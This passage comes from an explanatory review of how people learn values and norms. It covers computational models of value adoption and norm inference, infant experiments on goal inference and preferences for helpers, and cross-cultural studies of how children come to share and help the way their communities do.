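In the example with fixed attachments, the formula's result depends only on their relative sizes. If the learner valued the caregiver at 0.01 and the others at 0.001 each, she would still settle at 0.41. This implies that a child who hardly cared about anyone would take on other people's values as completely as a loving child would, which seems unlikely.

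People sometimes adopt a preference they have inferred, even one that costs them money. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) used the ultimatum game in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject splits that are unfair to them but seldom reject splits that are unfair in their favour.

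Participants first played for themselves. They then made decisions for an anonymous player called the Teacher and found out after each one what the Teacher would have preferred. Some had a Teacher who wanted to reject unequal splits, including those in the Teacher's favour. When these participants played for themselves again, they rejected splits in their own favour roughly ten percentage points more often than before, although this cost them money. Participants whose Teacher disliked only unfavourable splits showed no such increase. A model that inferred the Teacher's dislike of inequality explained the learning better than simple reinforcement learning did.

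In a second experiment, participants got no feedback on the most extreme splits. Those with the stricter Teacher rated extreme splits in their own favour as less fair than before, but the rise in rejections was small enough that it could have been chance.

Zhang and colleagues used a single Teacher, and participants knew nothing else about them, so the study did not test the main prediction of external alignment, that people move further towards those they care about more. If anything, the result suggests that people can adopt a preference from someone they have no attachment to. Adoption may also work in other ways. For example, *Value Internalization* (2024) models a learner that internalises values from a caregiver's social rewards.

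### Changing principles to fit attachments

The other meta-value, internal alignment, is a wish for consistency between principles and feelings. The learner, L, picks the weights that maximise

−Σᵢ (aᵢ − Σₚ w(p) × fₚ(L, i))²

As before, aᵢ is how much she currently values person i, including any attachment. The inner sum is how much she would value that person under her new principles alone. If she has no attachments beyond her principles, the two are already equal and nothing changes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. He can make his principles consistent with his love by caring less about the boundary between gay and straight people and more about people in general.

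Suppose that under a woman's principles, each of ten outsiders has a value of 0.1, which comes from her weight on all people. She then befriends one of them and forms an attachment of 1, so she values this friend at 1.1. No other principle covers outsiders, so she can reduce the gap between her principles and how much she values her friend only by changing her weight on all people. The best compromise between the friend and the other nine is (1.1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.2, which doubles the value she puts on the other nine, even though she may never have met them. Her in-group weight falls by 0.1 at the same time, so she values her own group as much as before.

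The principle that gains weight depends on who the friend is. In the simulations, an attachment to someone in the learner's group moved weight from kin to the in-group. An attachment to an outsider who belonged to the cooperative community raised the weight on indirect reciprocity. If the outsider didn't belong to that community either, only the principle that covers all people could account for the attachment. Hatred of one person narrowed the learner's concern instead.

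The researchers then followed a society that favoured family and group over many generations. When attachments formed at random and 5% of agents made a new one in each generation, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society came to favour broad principles after many generations, and at 25% it did so after three. When agents formed attachments mostly with people they already met often, the shift took about ten generations even at 25%. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed in any of these cases. The model therefore predicts that contact between groups broadens a society's values, and that separation can preserve narrow ones for a long time.

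A simulated society that began with broad principles did not adopt narrower ones when its members formed attachments within their own groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that moral change may work like a ratchet, since someone who values everyone already values her own group. But these simulations included only positive attachments. Hatred narrowed the values of individual learners in the same model, so a society whose members also came to hate outsiders might well adopt narrower principles.

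The prediction also depends on what people do about an inconsistency. The father could instead decide that his child is an exception, or love his child less, or never notice the conflict. The researchers mention these possibilities, but in their simulations people always resolve the inconsistency by changing their principles.

### Mistaking a norm for a value

The 2017 model explains people's actions by whom they care about. Suppose everyone in a village shares food because the neighbours gossip about anyone who doesn't. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that agents don't think about future repercussions, and they leave concerns about reputation to the two reciprocity principles. A learner using their model would probably conclude that the villagers care about each other. If she then adopted those values, she would care about her neighbours more than they cared about her.

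*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) treats norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, and desires as varying from person to person. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria might see a man carry his tray across the room to a return point. He may enjoy returning trays, or there may be a rule. She would learn little about his tastes by watching other diners, but she could better judge whether there is a rule, since it would apply to them too.

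To test whether people reason like this, Tan and Ong showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner left his tray on the table, and in the other, someone dropped paper in the street. An onlooker then either objected or said nothing. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again if the onlooker objected.

The researchers used some participants' answers about how norms and desires affect behaviour to set the numbers in several models, then compared the models' conclusions with those other participants drew. A model in which norms affect both desires and actions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the participants' conclusions. Two simpler models that also included norms and desires did almost as well, at 0.93 and 0.91. In the tray story, a model without norms did as well as the full one, so the evidence for including norms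 comes mainly from the littering story, where the correlation was 0.77 without them and 0.93 with them. Participants also already knew both norms, and an unfamiliar one might be harder to work out.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) applied the same idea to simulated agents that gather apples beside a river. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms while watching three experienced agents follow five real ones, such as cleaning the river when it got dirty. Within 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the real norms on average, whereas methods that learn by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only about a third of the norms it came to believe in were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got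 that dirty.

The newcomer was also unsure about one real norm, a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, and gave it a probability of only 40%. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, so they often failed, and the newcomer took their failure as evidence that the duty didn't exist. When older agents died and new ones replaced them, prohibitions survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, while duties could disappear even with lifespans of 600.

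Separating norms from desires in the model doesn't guarantee that an observer can tell them apart, just as the girl couldn't tell whether the boy with the bucket cared about the child or wanted the teacher's praise. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured this ambiguity with simulated players who proposed splits in the ultimatum game. Each player's demand was a mixture:

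demand = v × (what its values favour) + (1 − v) × (what it thinks others expect)

A player that demands 600 out of 1,000 may want 600 and ignore expectations (v = 1), or it may want 700, think that others expect 500, and give both equal weight (v = 0.5). When the observer had seen only the first few rounds, an average of 69 combinations of values and weights fitted what a player had done. With more rounds, the observer could narrow these to one only about 60% of the time. Real people's values would be harder to infer, because these players followed the formula exactly and the observer knew the formula.

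Asking about situations that would change players' expectations helped. The observer asked players what they would have demanded if someone had rejected an earlier proposal instead of accepting it, or vice versa. A different response to the proposal would change what a player thinks others expect, but not what the player values. After ten rounds of play, asking an average of fewer than two such questions raised the share of players for whom only one explanation remained from 57% to 84%.

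### What the modellers supplied

In the 2017 model, the learner learns how much weight each principle has, but the researchers chose the principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because a machine with too little built-in structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much might be unable to represent the values people hold. Their six principles leave out the idea that someone deserves more because she worked harder. The principles also don't vary with the situation, but a mother who rightly favours her own child at home should treat all the children equally when she accompanies a school trip.

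The researchers also gave the learner information about how much every outcome benefited each person. This is a large assumption, because cultures disagree about what is good for people as well as about whose good matters. A glass of wine may be a generous gift in one home and an insult in another. The model can learn that a host cares about her guests, but only if it is given information about what would please them. The researchers leave the problem of learning what benefits people to future work.

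Some values may be hard to learn from behaviour, because people care about many outcomes that they never get a chance to influence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that a learner could infer some of these values from others, since people often value one thing for the sake of something more basic. For example, someone who wants clean rivers because she cares about her children's health probably wants clean air too, even if she has never had a say over it. The 2017 model treats the weights on its principles as varying independently within a group, so it has no such links between values.

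The model's largest assumption is that the learner wants to adopt the values of people she cares about. The researchers gave her this wish, so the simulations show what would follow if learners had it, not whether children do. Oldenburg and Tan also built in their agents' motive to comply with norms, but they argue that this matters less for machines, since designers can often make a machine want to comply. Designers who used external alignment would also have to decide whom the machine should value at the start, and how strongly. In the caregiver example, that decision alone raised the learner's in-group weight from 0.41 to 0.54.

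## What infants and young children infer from others' actions

The learner in the 2017 model started with a formula for how people choose, which let it interpret other people's choices. Psychologists have had to test whether infants can interpret actions at all. Infants can't explain what they think, so researchers measure where they look, what they reach for and what they do after watching an adult.

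### Watching someone reach

Infants usually look longer at events they find new or surprising. Researchers therefore show an infant the same event until she loses interest, then change part of it. If she looks longer after one change than after another, the first change probably mattered more to how she understood the event.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) describes a classic experiment that Woodward published in 1998. An actor repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then switched places. In some trials the actor reached to the same side as before, now for the ball, and in others she reached to the other side for the bear. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though her arm moved just as it had before. Many laboratories have replicated this finding.

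The infants probably weren't just linking the hand with the bear because the two kept touching, since infants don't respond this way when the moving thing isn't recognisable as an agent.

Another ambiguity is harder to remove. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that an actor who picks the bear over the ball may want the bear or may want to avoid the ball, and that researchers have usually assumed the actor wants the bear. The two explanations predict different behavior when the options change. If the ball appears next to a new toy, an actor who wants to avoid the ball will take the new toy, while one who wanted the bear could take either.

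Very young infants don't make even the simple inference. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick up objects without help, look equally long at both reaches. Actions with more than one step are harder still to interpret. According to *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023), toddlers and older infants who see someone open a box with a toy inside infer that she wants the toy, but younger infants don't. Young infants also fail to use such steps themselves. When a toy they want is out of reach on a blanket, they don't pull the blanket towards them, even though they are physically able to.

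### Expecting the direct route

Adults who watched the dot in the maze seemed to expect it to avoid needless effort. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether one-year-olds expect the same.

The infants watched an animation in which a small circle reached a larger one by jumping over a block. After the block disappeared, they looked longer when the small circle repeated the jump than when it went straight across, even though they had never seen it take the straight path. Other infants, who had watched the circle jump with no block in its way, showed no such difference. The first group had apparently expected the circle to take the most direct route available.

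The infants need not have thought of the circle as wanting anything. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, two of the same researchers, Csibra and Gergely (1998), compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road, "to get to the other side" and because it wanted to be there. The first explains the action by its result, the second by a state of mind. They argue that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and that children later build the second kind on top of it.

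An observer who explained actions only by the actual situation would not understand why a chicken crossed the road for corn that somebody had already taken away. She would need to recognize that the chicken wanted the corn and thought it was still there.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Looking times suggest that infants connect an action with a goal, but they don't reveal much about what an infant thinks the goal is. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) introduced a way for 18-month-olds to show what they think the goal is.

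Forty children took part in the experiment, which used five objects built for the study, such as a toy dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a loop that fitted over a prong. Ten of the children first watched an adult perform the intended action three times with each object. Another ten watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or he dropped the loop beside the prong, and he showed no disappointment. A third group watched him handle the objects without attempting the intended actions, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

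The children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it succeed. The two control groups performed it in 10 and 12 trials. The children who had seen only failures took an average of 5.1 seconds, only about a second longer than those who had seen the act succeed, so they weren't finding it by trial and error.

The adult was only pretending to try, so the children technically misread him, as the children who watched their parents give away sweets probably misread their parents. Their inference about him was still the sensible one, and it went beyond anything they had seen him achieve.

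A child might reach the same result without thinking about the adult's intentions, since seeing a loop fall next to a prong may be enough to suggest that one fits over the other. Meltzoff's third group provides partial evidence against this explanation, because those children also saw the loop pass the prong and drop beneath it. In a second experiment, he compared a person with a machine whose pincers slipped off the dumbbell in much the same way. Of the 30 children who watched the person fail, 18 pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 3 of the 30 who watched the machine did.

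The second experiment had no group that saw the machine succeed, so toddlers may just be less inclined to learn from machines. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, cite later work in which children also completed failed actions, and critics who doubt that children do so because they understand intentions.

### Copying steps that achieve nothing

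Meltzoff also found that toddlers would copy pointless actions as well as infer unseen goals. Nine of the ten children who had watched the adult handle the objects to no purpose copied at least one of his actions, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Only two of the other 30 children did anything similar.

Infants may be selective about which odd actions they copy. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 27 infants aged 14 months watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free for some infants, while for the others she said she was cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with her hands free touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

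The researchers proposed that infants reason about efficiency. If an adult uses her head when her hands are free, the infant infers that she must have a reason, and that perhaps the head works better. If her hands are busy, that is an obvious reason to use her head, but it doesn't apply to the infant. However, all infants in both groups also pressed the lamp with their hands, so even those who copied the head touch did not treat it as the only sensible way.

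Researchers have since proposed simpler explanations. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication in Leipzig, where researchers concluded that distraction had probably caused the difference. An adult wrapped in a blanket is an odd sight, and an infant looking at the blanket may pay less attention to the head.

*Rationality or Resonance* (Sperotto, 2012) describes another rival explanation, proposed by Paulus and colleagues in 2011, that watching an action activates plans for movements the infant can already make. A baby who leans forward needs her hands for support, so she may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are resting on the table. Both rival explanations fit the original percentages without assuming that infants reason about why the adult used her head. The head-touch study is therefore weaker evidence of goal inference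 than the experiment with failed attempts.

Horner and Whiten tested over-imitation, the copying of useless steps, in older children. They showed 16 children, aged three and four, how to get a sticker out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier, and then used it to pull the sticker out through a door at the front. Each child tried both an opaque box and a transparent one in which the barrier was visible. The researchers ran the same test with 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, with food as the reward.

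| Who was tested | Box tried first | Useless insertions, opaque box | Useless insertions, transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Transparent | 8% | 0% |
| Children | Opaque | 71% | 80% |
| Children | Transparent | 80% | 75% |

The figures are the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole. The chimpanzees largely stopped putting the stick in that hole once they could see the barrier, but the children kept doing it.

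In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying. In the main study, she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker and left the room, but they still copied her.

Horner and Whiten tested whether the chimpanzees understood that a tool has to touch the food and that a barrier stops the tool. They didn't give the children these tests, relying instead on earlier research showing that children of this age understand such things. They think the children probably saw the useless step as intentional. In a study they cite by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a mistaken step after the demonstrator said "Oops". *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) found a similar contrast with a different task, in which chimpanzees mainly reproduced results,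 while children often reproduced actions.

The chimpanzees' approach is better for getting stickers out of boxes, but it would fail with many conventions. Suppose a family taps its glasses on the table before drinking. The tap doesn't affect the water, so a newcomer who copied only the steps that helped her drink would never learn it. She could learn it by copying everything, or by considering a goal that she can't see in the outcome, such as doing things the way this family does them. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions, which would explain why the children copied so faithfully.

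Their experiment doesn't test that suggestion directly, because each child watched only one person and, unlike the visitor to the foreign cafeteria, had no way to tell a convention from a habit.

### Helping a stranger

A toddler who completes a failed action may just want to play with the toy, but if she does it for someone else's benefit, she must also have some motive to help. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 infants aged 18 months in a room with a man they had just met. He kept running into difficulties, such as dropping a marker he couldn't reach or bumping into closed cabinet doors with his arms full of magazines.

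Each of the ten tasks had a control version in which the same thing happened but caused the adult no problem. For example, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. An infant who simply liked picking things up would have done so in both versions.

In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing more often when the man needed help, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually acted after about five seconds, and in 84% of cases they helped within the first ten, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. He never rewarded or thanked them. Three chimpanzees raised by humans also handed a familiar caretaker things she was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problems.

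Warneken and Tomasello conclude that helping of this kind requires both understanding the other person's goal and having an altruistic motive. The control versions are good evidence that the infants understood the goal, at least in the six tasks. The evidence for an altruistic motive is weaker, because picking up a marker takes an infant very little effort. The infant might also enjoy joining in with an adult, or dislike seeing a task left unfinished.

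A follow-up study made some of these alternatives less likely. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that infants and chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person whether or not they got a reward, and also when helping took more effort.

Children can understand someone's goal before they can help appropriately. Fourteen-month-olds can work out which of two objects someone wants, but toddlers often fail to help appropriately until well into their second year. Warneken and Tomasello think 18-month-olds are too young to have had much spoken encouragement to help, though they accept that parents may have given some. What parents encourage also differs between societies.

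### Preferring those who help

If infants also preferred helpful people to unhelpful ones, they would have a head start in learning whom to trust and perhaps whose values to adopt. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reported an experiment with infants of 6 and 10 months. They watched a puppet show in which a shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the infants both characters, they tended to choose the helper.

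Fourteen of the 16 older infants and all 12 of the younger ones reached for the helper (Medical Xpress, 2007). A second experiment ruled out the possibility that infants simply liked upward movement. In a third, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer. The researchers argued that because the infants had no stake in what happened, their evaluations had "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements" (quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman).

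Scarf and colleagues proposed that the infants were drawn to the climber's happy bouncing at the top of the hill after the helper's push, rather than to the helping. They found that infants chose whichever character was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied that the climber's gaze matters. If its eyes don't point up the hill, infants may not realise that it wants to get there, and then they wouldn't see either push as help.

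In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger test of 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents. They published their plan in advance and included 567 of the infants in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the hill show, 49.34% chose the helper. The rest saw characters push an object with no goals up or down the hill, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

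If about half of the 567 infants saw the hill show, the margin of error on the 49.34% would be roughly six percentage points. A preference close to the original 26 out of 28 would have been obvious.

Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 study, is also the senior author of the replication. She and her colleagues conclude that the preference in this task is weaker than previously estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist. Reinecke (2025) reports in *Are babies moral blank slates?* that Michael Frank, who founded the ManyBabies consortium that ran the project, warned against deciding too quickly that the original finding was wrong.

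Reinecke also notes that the new study used a video instead of live puppets, which may have changed how infants engaged with the show. But according to ManyBabies, the project was modelled on a video version that Hamlin had already used in her 2015 replication, which weakens this explanation.

The null result could mean that the infants didn't work out what the climber wanted, or that they did but had no preference between the two characters. Either way, the hill experiment no longer gives good grounds for assuming that infants are born preferring helpers. The evidence that infants infer goals from reaching doesn't depend on this experiment.

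### From a goal to a value

Helping is the most demanding of these measures. An infant who looks longer at one event than another can tell the two apart, but may not care how either turns out. An infant who reaches for a puppet prefers it, perhaps because of its colour or the way it moved. To hand a man a marker he dropped, but not one he threw away, a toddler needs some idea of what he wants and some reason to act on it.

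Even then, she has inferred only what he wants at that moment. He may value tidiness, or hate waste, or care about finishing a drawing for his daughter. The experiments couldn't show whether infants can tell such values apart, because they used only brief scenes, usually with one person or character pursuing one goal.

These experiments also didn't test whether a child comes to hold a value because she has seen others act on it. Meltzoff's toddlers adopted the adult's goal in a limited sense when they pulled the dumbbell apart, but they didn't have to give anything up to do so, and the study ended there. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, nobody demonstrated helping. The infants were already willing to help when they arrived, and the experiment can't show where that willingness came from.

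## How children come to help the way their community does

Toddlers may help a stranger without a demonstration, but communities differ in what they expect people to give, and to whom, so children still have to learn what theirs expects. To find out when they learn this, psychologists give the same task to children of different ages in several societies and compare their choices with what local adults do or think is right.

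In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (2026), Dorsa Amir of Duke University and colleagues studied more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 from the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. The children played four games in which being fair, trusting, forgiving or honest often meant giving up sweets. The researchers also asked children and adults in each place what the right thing to do was.

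Younger children in all five societies mostly put their own interests first. From about the age of eight, children's choices increasingly matched their community's values, including what local adults thought was right about fairness and trust, so the differences between societies grew. Honesty developed more slowly, because children often knew they should tell the truth before they consistently did so, much as the younger children in the sticker study knew they should share equally. Children and adults in all five societies agreed strongly that people should forgive accidental mistakes, so children had no local difference to learn about forgiveness.

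In some of the societies, older children became more likely to turn down an unfair advantage or to share sweets with someone anonymous. Shuar children, who live where resources are sometimes scarce, focused on avoiding waste. If turning down an unequal split means nobody gets the sweets, a Shuar child could reasonably object to the waste. Amir and colleagues had also asked the adults, so they could tell that these children were following a local norm, not breaking one.

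Children everywhere get better at controlling themselves and thinking about other people as they grow up, but that alone would not explain why children in different places changed in different directions.

*The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015) found a similar split among 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies objected to getting less than a peer, but the societies differed in whether children also objected to getting more. Refusing the larger share, which means giving something up, seems to depend more on where a child grows up.

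### Small requests and costly gifts

In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) found much less variation in everyday life. They analysed over 1,000 small requests in video recordings of more than 350 people, who spoke eight languages between them. Someone might ask a relative to pass a utensil or help move something heavy. On average, people complied with 79% of requests, rejected 10% and ignored 11%.

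Some communities differed from the average. According to the University of Sydney's *Study shows humans around the world like to help* (2023), speakers of Murrinhpatha in northern Australia ignored 26% of requests and rejected about the same share as everyone else, so they must have complied with roughly 64%. But in every community people complied far more often than they refused. They gave a reason for 74% of refusals and only 4% of the times they complied, which suggests that people treat helping as the default and refusing as something to explain.

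People can agree about small requests and still differ over large ones. In the simple model of helping, someone helps when w × the other person's gain is more than her own loss, where w is how much she cares about that person. Suppose w is 0.3 in one village and 0.6 in another. When someone passes a knife, the cook gains 1 and the helper loses 0.1, so people in both villages pass it. When someone gives away some food, a neighbour gains 2 and the giver loses 1. The gift is worth 0.6 to a giver in the first village, so she keeps the food, and 1.2 to a giver in the second, so she gives it away. An observer who only saw people passing knives would not discover that the villages differ, however many times she watched.

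The recordings also involved family, friends and neighbours, while sharing games often involve anonymous strangers. Rossi and colleagues note that sharing varies between cultures particularly when the stakes are high and people are anonymous. Since the recordings differ from the games in both stakes and anonymity, comparing them doesn't show which matters more.

With a large gift, unlike a borrowed knife, people also have to consider who is entitled to what and who will owe something afterwards. The University of Sydney gives the example of wealthier Orma villagers in Kenya, whose neighbours expect them to pay for public projects. The Gnau of Papua New Guinea would probably reject such a gift because it would create an awkward obligation to repay it.

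In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested help that took little effort but was needed more in some cases than in others. They observed 336 children aged four to nine, each paired with a child of the same age and sex who was playing a marble game. Sometimes the marbles fell through a hidden hole in a cup or bag, and sometimes the player couldn't open a box that the watching child had already learned to open. The watching child could step in, explain what to do, or both.

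| Community | Any help with the box | Any help with the marbles | Stepped in and explained (box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua, Bolivia | 88% | 76% | 9% |
| Hai//om, Namibia | 85% | 70% | 10% |
| Germans | 85% | 62% | 34% |
| Wichí, Argentina | 84% | 67% | 7% |
| Samburu, Kenya | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Kikuyu, Kenya | 75% | 45% | 12% |

The figures are estimated probabilities, averaged across ages. The communities differed less in how likely children were to help with the box, where the player needed help, than with the marbles, which the player could easily pick up alone. Between the ages of four and nine, help with the marbles fell by 20 to 27 percentage points in every community, while help with the box hardly changed. Children in all the communities were apparently learning to tell when someone needed help. Children's behavior can therefore change a lot with age without moving closer to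 a local norm.

The clearest cultural difference was in how children helped. German children were about three times as likely as children in any other community to both open the box and explain it. Zeidler and colleagues point out that middle-class German parents tend to teach by demonstrating and talking a lot, while children in the other communities mostly learn by joining in. The German children may have been giving the kind of help they were used to getting. However, Germany was the only urban, industrialised society in the study, and the researchers suggest that schooling and habits of conversation may also shape how children help.

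### What mothers ask of infants

Parents in different cultures begin to involve children in tasks differently at about the age when children start to help. *Culture-Specific Socialization in the First Year Predicts Infants' Prosocial Development* (Koester, Periard and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 German and 87 Japanese families and found that by 16 months, mothers in the two countries had distinct ways of giving their infants small tasks.

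Vreden and colleagues (2026) studied infants and their mothers in the United Kingdom and Uganda. Ugandan mothers were more assertive when they wanted the infant to help, giving clear, direct instructions. People in Britain more often present helping as a personal choice, according to Durham University's *How parents shape helpfulness in babies across cultures* (2026). Infants with more assertive mothers helped more, both when asked and spontaneously.

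Ugandan infants helped more spontaneously, but British infants helped more when asked. Assertiveness alone would have led Ugandan infants to help more in both situations, so something else must affect at least the response to requests. The link between individual mothers' assertiveness and their infants' helping could also run the other way, since mothers may give more instructions to infants who already tend to follow them. And because the researchers observed the mothers' style while the infants were being asked to help, an assertive mother may simply have got her way on that occasion. The link with spontaneous help is better evidence of a lasting change.

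*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Development of Prosocial Behaviour in Infancy* (Buryn-Weitzel, 2022) compared the same two countries and also found that not all kinds of generosity vary together. Ugandan infants were more likely than British ones to help an adult at 18 months, but no more likely to share a toy. *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) studied 43 British and 39 Ugandan infants. How much mothers guided and encouraged the infant predicted helping in Britain, while how strongly they held goals such as obedience predicted it in Uganda. With samples this small, the research could easily have missed a modest difference in toy sharing.

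Infants sometimes help even when it means giving up something they want. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) found that 19-month-olds repeatedly gave appealing food to a stranger without being told to. The five-year-olds in the sweet games were self-interested, but a stranger in the room probably appeals to a child more strongly than an anonymous person who will get a sweet later.

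### Watching, being told, being asked and being corrected

None of these comparisons shows how a child learns what her community expects. She might watch people share, hear an adult explain the rule, carry a plate to a neighbour because her mother asked her to, or be scolded for eating everything herself.

In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) asked 66 adults in two villages in the Republic of the Congo how they had learned to share. The villages are home to both BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers. When asked about sharing within their own group, 63% of Bandongo said someone had instructed them, compared with 13% of BaYaka. Observation or imitation accounted for 77% of BaYaka answers and 23% of Bandongo answers.

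The difference may come from the norms themselves. Among BaYaka, anyone who has something should share it, and anyone may ask for some. A child can learn that by watching a few meals. Bandongo sharing depends on family ties and status, and people keep track of debts, so a child who sees her father give fish to one man and sell it to another may need someone to explain why. Lew-Levy and colleagues add that Bandongo households have more private space and are further apart, so a child has less to see.

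The percentages measure what adults remember, and the researchers counted only the first kind of learning each person mentioned. No BaYaka adult reported learning by doing a task for someone, although the researchers had seen children carrying plates of food to other households every evening. People probably remember being lectured about selfishness better than running an errand.

Asking children to help may make helping less appealing to them. Skrobanek, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2026), in *Others' requests may dampen the desire to do good*, told stories about helping and sharing to 686 children aged 6 to 11 in five cultural settings. The children thought that helping or sharing was less desirable and less satisfying when someone had requested it. The size of the effect varied between cultures, and the researchers could not explain this by how far children had internalised the norms or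 how free they felt to choose. Because the children were judging stories, the study doesn't show whether frequent requests make a child less willing to help in the long run.

Adults can correct children bluntly or indirectly. Among the Aka of Central Africa, caregivers may withhold food from a child who won't share, or gossip about, insult or hit her. BaYaka adults denounce selfishness in public speeches or act out selfish behaviour to make people laugh, and seldom single anyone out. This lets every child present learn from one person's mistake.

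Children also correct each other. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) studied 535 children aged 5 to 15. Children in all six societies punished unfair sharing between others, and some gave up their own rewards to do so. Children in Canada and the United States punished more when they didn't have to give up rewards, while children in Uganda punished selfishness more when they did. A newcomer to any of these societies could learn from other children's reactions as well as from adults. But the study measured how children enforce fairness, not how much the punished children learned.

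### Learning a rule from a few examples

Prohibitions are hard to learn by observation, because when everyone obeys a rule there may be nothing to see. Nichols gives an example from parts of south India, where it is wrong to marry a parallel cousin (the child of your mother's sister or father's brother) but not a cross-cousin (the child of your mother's brother or father's sister). Parts of Korea forbid all marriages between first cousins, and Saudi Arabia permits them.

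Suppose a girl in south India hears adults object to four proposed marriages, all between parallel cousins. She is considering a broad rule that forbids marriage between any first cousins and a narrow rule that forbids it only between parallel cousins. If half of all proposals between cousins involve parallel cousins, the chance that all four objections would involve parallel cousins is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow rule. If she first thought the rules equally likely, she should now be 16/17, or 94%, confident in the narrow one, even though nobody has told her that cross-cousins may marry.

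Psychologists call this the size principle. When several rules fit all the examples, the rule that covers the fewest other cases gains the most support, and its advantage grows with each example. Nichols includes it among recent attempts to explain moral learning as statistical learning. This calculation works only if the girl hears a representative sample of objections. If cross-cousins in her village hardly ever propose to marry, she can learn very little from the lack of objections to such marriages.

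Young children can infer a rule from very few examples. In research that Lew-Levy and colleagues review, three-year-olds who had seen an adult use an object just once protested when someone else used it differently. A child who generalises this quickly will learn many real norms, but she will also mistake some personal habits for rules.

Testimony, or learning from what other people say, can correct such mistakes or prevent them. One Bandongo woman recalled that her father had found her eating everything she had cooked and told her to give some to others, even if only a little. From that one remark she learned that there was a rule and that a small gift would satisfy it. Both would have taken her many meals to work out by watching.

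Reminding children of a norm can change what they do. In another study that Lew-Levy and colleagues review, German children aged six to nine shared more when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished. They already knew the norm, but they didn't always act on it without a prompt.

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) tested how children in eight societies responded to norms that were new to them. It found that this responsiveness develops similarly across societies and takes hold in middle childhood, when children's generosity also starts to differ between societies. Arizona State University's *Choose the generous reward* (2019) calls this period a shared window in which children begin to adopt local adults' norms. On this view, children in different societies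 all become more willing to follow norms, but they behave differently because their local norms differ.

### Shared circumstances

For fairness and trust, children become more like local adults as they get older, as transmission predicts, but they also share those adults' surroundings. A Shuar child who has known scarcity might decide for herself that waste is foolish, and her grandmother might independently have decided the same. Shuar adults call avoiding waste a norm, which makes transmission more likely but doesn't prove it, since people often come to approve of what they have good reason to do anyway.

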